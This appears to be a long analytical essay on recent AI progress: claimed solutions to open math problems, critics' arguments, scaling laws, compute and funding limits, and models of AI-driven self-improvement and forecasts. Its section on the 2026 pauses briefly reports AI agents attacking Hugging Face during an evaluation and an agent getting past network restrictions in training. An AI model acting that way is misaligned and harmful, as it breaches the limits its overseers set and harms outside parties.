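Unsolved problems are a better test of depth than benchmarks with known answers, since no model can have seen the solution. But some claims that AI has solved them have been false. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model had only found existing solutions.

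*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) made such claims easier to check. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026. He picked those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and a solution to each had to be worth a paper in a leading journal. A model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

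Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models on 68 problems. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Less systematic attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
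| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved two of the problems every time, so those successes were unlikely to be luck. Spending more helped with three others, but 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems all failed. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved. The scores probably understate the model's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it.

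Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from an unreleased OpenAI model. That is a striking change in two months, but nobody has run this model under the $300 limit, so its results aren't directly comparable with Astra's.

### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by that model about 372 groups of problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 percent of the groups and special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the claimed rate of full solutions is about 6 percent. The true rate may be higher, because the company published only results it considered significant (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math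 Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the computer science results on the website of the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, lists a manuscript that claims a faster way to multiply matrices. Multiplying two tables of n rows and n columns takes roughly n^ω steps when n is very large, and researchers have tried since 1969 to reduce ω. Between 1990 and 2024 they lowered it from 2.3755 to 2.3713. The manuscript claims 2.25, a drop that would have taken about a thousand years at that pace. Another manuscript claims that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians had known only that the number needed was five, six or seven.

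These results have not been fully verified. About 42 percent come with a complete proof in Lean, which rules out logical mistakes, but somebody still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release the manuscripts, but the group hasn't endorsed the findings.

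OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 more. The withdrawn and revised manuscripts are a small share of the total, but the checking had barely begun.

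Even a valid Lean proof can confuse readers. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing liquids always have well-behaved solutions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen and colleagues at Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean code and the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper.

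In late October OpenAI released two more results. One is a proof, for any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn around. The other is a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, under which certain logic puzzles take exponentially longer to solve as they grow. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) names Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, among those leading the check. A third result, on whether the equations behind particle physics have a sound mathematical basis, can't yet count as evidence because OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examine it.

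AI has therefore solved old problems in mathematics, even if many of the manuscripts turn out to be wrong. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which OpenAI published in May, already showed that AI can make a significant contribution. Researchers have also solved an old problem in AI. When Herbert Simon made his chess forecast in 1957, he also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. A special-purpose program settled one well-known question in algebra in 1996, but no general system did anything comparable until the 2020s.

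### LeCun and Marcus

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* cites his 2024 remark that AI was not even as smart as a house cat because it couldn't plan or reason well and didn't understand the world.

Some of LeCun's arguments were specific enough to test. In 2022 he said that no model trained only on text, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within a year, models could answer questions about such situations. He also argued that errors accumulate. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each word, the chance that an answer of n words stays correct is (1 − e)^n. With e at 0.001, this is 37 percent for a thousand words and about 1 in 22,000 for ten thousand. But the formula assumes that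 a model can't correct its mistakes, and reasoning models do so constantly. Astra worked for 15 or 16 hours on each of the two Erdős problems it solved within the budget.

LeCun's main claim, that LLMs will not lead to human intelligence, is harder to refute because only a language model with human-level intelligence could prove him wrong. Even then, people would argue about whether a system trained on images and games was still a language model. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) shows that he hasn't changed his mind. His comparison with a cat is still fair for physical skills.

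In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The essay was wrong as a forecast that progress would stall, but partly right that neural networks would need help from programs that follow explicit rules. The proof checker Lean is such a program, and Nguyen counts the growing use of outside tools as a partial return to rule-based AI. But the network still has to find the proof, which is the part Marcus's critics find impressive.

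His complaint that models are unreliable also still holds, as the withdrawn manuscripts show. In 2024 he bet the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage that AI would not manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Recent models are already good at one of them, turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Others, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, look much further away. The bet is a good model for this dispute because it sets specific tasks and a deadline.

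### Karpathy and Sutskever

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence was about ten years away. He thought AI agents couldn't learn on the job and were of little help with the unusual program he had just written. By January 2026 he reported that agents were writing about 80 percent of his code, up from about 20 percent in November. This refutes his earlier impression of coding agents more than his forecast, which can't be proved wrong until artificial general intelligence either arrives much sooner or fails to arrive by about 2035. His forecast is also compatible with fundamental progress, since the main uses of an advance can come decades later, as the transistor did after quantum mechanics.

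In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students who trained AlexNet, said that companies had spent about five years mainly making models bigger, and that the field now had to return to research. He thinks models generalise far worse than people do. He described a model that fixes one programming error by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

AI has clearly improved since then, which would count against Sutskever if companies had only spent more, but would support him if they had found new methods. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because OpenAI has published so little about how it trained its best models. His claim could be refuted in principle, but not with public information. Nor does it imply that earlier advances weren't fundamental, since a field can make one fundamental advance and then need another.

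### Continual learning, data and planning

Several critics argue that benchmarks distract from basic problems that AI hasn't solved. They most often mention continual learning, data efficiency and hierarchical planning.

Continual learning means improving through experience, as a new employee does. A model's weights normally stop changing when its developer finishes training it. The model can still keep notes and reread them, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show that models can learn a new game this way. But the difference between the two harnesses' results shows that this learning depends heavily on the software that manages the notes. Nobody has shown that a model can build up months of experience as people do. Nguyen suggests that the problem may persist partly because researchers have no good benchmark for it.

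Data efficiency has improved least. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), while a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, a ratio of roughly 100,000 to 1. This comparison may exaggerate the gap, because evolution gave the child a head start and the model learns dozens of languages and most of science. Still, a person can learn to drive with tens of hours of practice, far less than any AI system needs.

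Hierarchical planning means splitting a goal into smaller goals, and those into still smaller ones. LeCun has long called this unsolved. That claim is now hard to defend for work on a computer. In Epoch AI's tests on the Erdős problems, models worked for up to three days, keeping a to-do list and handing parts of the work to copies of themselves. The claim remains much more plausible for robots, which have to plan movements as well as steps.

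*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a forum post from early 2025, turned doubts like these into a checklist. In its slow scenario, AI would keep improving on well-defined problems with clear answers but make much less difference elsewhere. Its fast scenario required superhuman results on tests such as FrontierMath, resistance to tricks, useful agents, and a fundamental new technique each year. AI has since achieved the mathematical results, and many programmers now rely on agents, but Nguyen finds that models are still easy to manipulate. Outsiders don't know whether the companies have found new techniques as important as the one behind reasoning models. AI is therefore well past the slow scenario in mathematics, but it may not be elsewhere.

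### Perez on technological revolutions

The economist Carlota Perez doubts that AI is a new technological revolution. *What Is AI's Place in History?* (Perez, 2024) defines one as a group of closely connected innovations, usually with a cheap input and a new infrastructure, that transforms the whole economy. Perez counts five since the 1770s. She places AI in the latest, the computing revolution that began with the microprocessor in the 1970s, because AI depends on powerful chips and the internet.

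Perez compares AI with plastics, which spread through nearly every industry in the middle of the age of mass production. She similarly argues that electricity belonged to the age of steel because it needed cheap steel for its equipment and cables. John Battelle, a technology journalist, agrees with her about AI but adds, in *Is AI the “Big Bang” or Merely a “Turning Point”?*, that AI will mark a turning point in the computing age only if it gives society as a whole, not just a few companies, control of its data.

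Perez classifies economic periods rather than predicting what AI can do, so no benchmark result could refute her. Her examples show that her view is compatible with fundamental progress. Electricity was among the deepest advances of the nineteenth century, whichever age it belongs to. Chemists could design nylon only after they accepted the new idea that plastics consist of very long molecules. She allows that AI, combined with biotechnology and new materials, might help start a sixth revolution. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) restated her position in December 2025 without needing to change it, although AI could by then do far more than in early 2024. Her scheme is therefore useful for thinking about policy, but it doesn't help us recognise when a technical field has begun to move faster.

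### Progress without an explanation

Deep learning is weakest on explanation. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in a speech accepting an award for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht. He said alchemists had made real advances in metals, dyes and glass despite having wrong ideas about why their methods worked. One of his examples was batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers of a network. Nearly everyone used it, and the usual explanation was that it kept the inputs to each layer stable. The next year, a group at MIT tested that explanation and found that this stability had little to do with the benefit.

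LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong. He said useful devices often come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He was right that missing theory doesn't prevent progress, but Rahimi was also right that researchers had accepted an explanation without testing it.

In practice, larger neural networks usually do better, and training usually works. Classical theory had suggested otherwise. According to Nguyen, it implied that very large networks would memorise their examples and do poorly on new ones, and that training would get stuck on bad solutions. Researchers have since found partial explanations for both results.

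Scaling laws, the field's best-known regularities, describe how a model's prediction error falls as developers use more compute, data or weights. In the simplest form, error is proportional to C^(−α), where C is training compute. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI estimated α at about 0.05, so ten times as much compute cuts the error by about 11 percent. Companies can use such a law to predict a model's final error before paying to train it, but not to predict which new tasks the model will be able to do. The law also doesn't explain why the exponent has that value.

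AI, with its scaling laws, resembles atomic physics after 1885, when the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found a simple formula for the wavelengths of hydrogen's visible light. His formula was very accurate, but nobody could explain it until Bohr did in 1913. Scaling laws are less impressive than Balmer's formula, because researchers keep revising them and the numbers vary with the data and training method.

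One theory goes further and predicts how the best step size in training changes with the size of a model. It studies what happens as the layers of a network become infinitely wide, which makes the mathematics much simpler. Developers can use the prediction to find a good step size on a small network and apply it to a large one, though the theory covers only a small part of what we would like to know.

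Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a trained network. In March 2025, a group at Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced the internal activity that represented Texas with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This is good evidence that the model identified the state as a step in its reasoning, because changing that step changed the answer. But the group said its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the questions it tried.

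*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that this kind of research and the mathematical work complement each other, as biology and physics do. It proposes the name "learning mechanics" for a mathematical theory that would predict the results of training from basic principles. Such a theory doesn't exist yet, but the paper describes several promising lines of work toward it, along with many open questions.

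Deep learning has developed more like powered flight than like quantum mechanics. Quantum mechanics had its theory within three years, and most of the uses came later. In flight, a practical theory of wings came about fifteen years after the first aircraft, and AlexNet is now fourteen years old. The comparison is slightly too favorable to AI, because mathematicians had worked out the basics of lift within three years of the first aircraft, while there is still no equally basic and accepted account of why large networks learn so well. Under the definition used here, a new method is enough for depth, so deep learning qualifies, as flight did. Anyone who requires a new explanation, as some philosophers do, would have to say that AI has not yet made fundamental progress as a science.

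AI is now bringing the same difficulty to mathematics, where people want to know both whether a statement is true and why. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture takes 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says it has already led to further work. The Lean version is 1.2 million lines long.

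## How long could the present period in AI last?

Deep learning has already lasted longer than most earlier rapid periods, and researchers are still using it to solve harder problems. Progress sped up with reasoning models in September 2024, and two years of results suggest that this was more than a single jump. But records tend to come in bursts, so these results don't show how long the faster progress will last.

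### Chips, power and money

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If both trends continue, the largest training run's share of that capacity will rise by about a third each year. If the share is 1 percent today, it would reach 100 percent in about fifteen years, so other limits will probably matter sooner.

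One of these is money. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to invest 77 percent more than in 2025. Three more years of such growth would bring their spending to about $4 trillion a year, more than a tenth of the present American economy. Investors might fund that if AI earned enough, but spending can't keep growing much faster than the economy for long.

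Power and local opposition are also constraints. Epoch AI put the largest working AI data centre at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition had stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that companies had cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years. That is still small compared with $725 billion in a single year.

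A shortage of chips would slow progress without stopping it. If growth in compute fell from fivefold to twofold a year while algorithmic efficiency kept tripling, progress measured on a logarithmic scale would slow by about a third, and by more if better methods also depend on more compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a new method helps only if there is enough compute to use it, so capability stops rising soon after compute does. They add that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies were building large models. If budgets were fixed, researchers might look for different methods.

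### Easy gains

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. One of his reasons is that companies could increase reinforcement learning cheaply only while it was a small part of training. A tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by 9 percent if reinforcement learning takes up 1 percent of the budget, but makes training 5.5 times as expensive if it takes up half.

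This is a good reason to expect one source of rapid gains to run out, but others could replace it. Higher revenue can pay for more compute, and METR found that the recent speed-up at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute. Ord's forecast covers 2027 and later, so the steady progress of 2026 isn't evidence against it.

Some improvements also have a low limit. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. If training has two stages that cost the same, and a new method cuts the cost of one by 90 percent, the total cost falls to 55 percent of what it was. Even if that stage became free, the total would fall only to 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the part that nobody has improved limits it.

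### The pauses of 2026

Companies can also slow down on purpose. In August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. According to *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

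Pauses of a few weeks hardly affect the trend. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, two weeks of progress amounts to about half a point, less than the uncertainty in most models' scores. A long pause by one company might not affect the index either, because it follows whichever company is ahead.

### When AI does AI research

AI differs from the earlier cases because its products can do some of the field's research. This is not entirely new, since engineers use computers to design better chips, an example given in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare three kinds of invention. The light bulb raised productivity only until everyone had one. The electric dynamo had longer effects because it led to many other inventions and kept improving. The microscope made research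 itself more efficient. They think AI that generates text and images resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. Unlike a microscope, though, AI may eventually be able to do something like designing its own successor.

The equation for research productivity shows what would follow:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Let A be the efficiency of AI software and S the research effort. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. S is then proportional to A, so S = cA for some constant c, and

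growth rate of A = α × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. Self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up without more people or chips, therefore requires λ/β > 1. Automating all AI research isn't enough by itself, because the problems may get harder faster than the AI researchers multiply.

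Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a single AI that writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have doubled its efficiency, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up even though each doubling still needs more work than the last.

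Even progress that is slowing can be fast at first. Suppose software efficiency initially doubles in a month and λ/β is 0.7, with λ at 1. Each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, yet efficiency rises about 30-fold in the first ten months. If λ/β is 3 instead, each doubling takes only 63 percent as long as the last, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after 81 days. Efficiency can't become infinite, so the ratio would have to fall at some point, but nobody knows how far away that point is.

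### Estimates of the ratio

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated λ/β for several kinds of software.

| Kind of software | Central estimate of λ/β | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (the Stockfish program) | 0.83 | about 0.6–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

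The chess estimate is the best of these, because Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of the program's strength and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. For each of the others, they had only one average rate of improvement, and they measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. A different rule for whom to count could change those results considerably.

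Many people estimate the ratio by dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish, this gives 55/23, or 2.4, almost three times the result of the more careful method. The shortcut is exact only when both rates have been steady for a long time.

Forethought's best guess was that the ratio for AI software is between 1 and 4. It started from figures like those in the table, then allowed for better ways of using trained models and for entirely new abilities, each of which might double the ratio. These allowances are guesses, and without them the evidence fits a ratio above or below 1. Forethought lowered its range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed number of chips.

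### Experiments need compute

That reduction is needed because AI researchers have to run experiments as well as think, and better software doesn't supply more chips. Suppose research effort, S, combines AI labour, L, with experimental compute, E, so that S = L^(1−k) × E^k. If E is fixed and L grows in proportion to A, S grows only as A^(1−k). The condition then becomes (1 − k) × λ/β > 1. If k is 2/3, λ/β has to be more than 3.

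Figures for AI companies in an automatically generated summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* lead to roughly this result. The growth rates imply a ratio of about 0.96 when compute also grows. With compute fixed and k at 2/3, the effective ratio is about 0.32, far too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

Forethought replies that more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, they could run many more experiments on the same chips. E would then effectively grow with A, and the original condition would apply again. AI researchers might also choose better experiments, stop the unpromising ones early and learn more from small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute.

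This reply works only if cheap experiments remain informative. If researchers always need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, the cost of a useful experiment may not fall at all. The known examples are mixed: some training procedures help about equally at every model size, while the transformer's advantage grew with scale. An AI company could answer much of this question by randomly assigning different amounts of compute to similar research teams and comparing their results.

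Training time is a weaker objection. A new model can take months to train, which would delay each round of improvement. But Forethought points out that companies could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run instead of building a larger model.

### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the whole loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, and they assume that an equal gain in efficiency has the same effect. They also assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which implies that 1 percent more effort eventually brings 1 percent more efficiency.

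Suppose a new model scores one point higher and makes research 15 percent more productive. That eventually raises efficiency by about 15 percent, which adds about one more point (6.5 × 0.15), as much as the first gain. If each point adds more than 15 percent to research productivity, progress speeds up on its own.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that productivity currently rises 9 percent for each point that a model's score increases. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and staff at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 4^(1/16), or about 1.09 per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

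Feedback below the threshold can still have a large effect. At 9 percent, each extra point eventually produces a little over half a point more, which produces about a third of a point, and so on. A one-point gain from other causes therefore grows to about 2.3 points and then stops. So the doubling METR estimates for Anthropic could be real without being self-sustaining.

The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain figures. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and effort triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which AI has already passed. But they use the same shortcut that nearly tripled the estimate for chess. If it exaggerates the return on research as much here, the threshold is about 45 percent. Employees reported the fourfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A twofold gain would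 give only 4 percent per point. In a note published by METR (2026), two of these researchers call their figures very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What AI companies and outsiders have found

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Humans still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so a newer model might rate the same work differently. The figure also doesn't measure how fast the work is going.

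OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, but this increase doesn't show how many more discoveries researchers make.

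Other evidence comes closer to measuring research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models from 2025. METR tested AI models on a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each for compute, but they made only small improvements. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work for each further 1 percent improvement, though it considers this estimate very uncertain.

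Kirgis and colleagues ran a more open-ended test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), giving agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. An OpenAI model tested on one of the questions produced a similar result. Two cases are very few, and authors may judge other answers to their own questions harshly. Still, the outcome suggests that doing the engineering and producing good research are different abilities. It also fits the idea that AI may first speed up the parts of research that are easy to check, leaving progress limited by how fast people can do the rest.

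*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that current tests measure parts of the self-improvement loop but don't show how much a better AI researcher speeds up later AI development. Judging that requires looking at the pace of progress itself. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Naam argues that this pace is not increasing, and the steady rise of the public index since 2024 supports him. METR's estimate for Anthropic is the main evidence against his view, but its range is too wide to establish a lasting doubling. Even if the pace had clearly increased, one would still have to show that the cause was AI's own contribution rather than growth in other research effort.

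### What forecasters expect

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) treats slower, steady and faster progress up to 2030 as all plausible. Forecasters who expect powerful AI soon mostly assume that the recent pace will continue or increase. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If the horizon keeps doubling at the estimated rate, a model would reach 2,000 hours, or a working year, in the autumn of 2028. At METR's longer-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, that would take until early 2030. If doublings slow down, as Ord's argument suggests, it would take longer still. These forecasts can use the same tasks and starting point and differ only in how long they assume the recent pace will last.

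The group's record so far is mixed. In its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), AI takes over most AI research during 2027. Later in 2025, the scenario's authors pushed back their own expected dates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is much more cautious. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100, the median expert in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047. But the panel's definition requires AI to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. An AI that could do most AI research but performed poorly in a few other professions would not count, so the panel and AI Futures disagree partly because they are predicting different things.

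Cautious forecasts like the panel's also have a poor record. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. The institute itself thinks recent benchmark results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is good evidence against the panel's shorter-term forecasts, but weaker evidence against its date of 2050, because an AI can win mathematics contests long before it can do every professional job.

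The definition of general AI alone can move its forecast date by several years. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a date of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The two questions had similar numbers of forecasters but used different tests.

The term "recursive self-improvement" causes similar confusion. According to METR's note, some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others require full automation or progress that keeps speeding up. Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. His claim is plainly true under the first definition, but nobody has shown that it is true under the others. Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. That could happen even if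 progress then slowed down, because each improvement could still be harder than the last when an AI does all the research.
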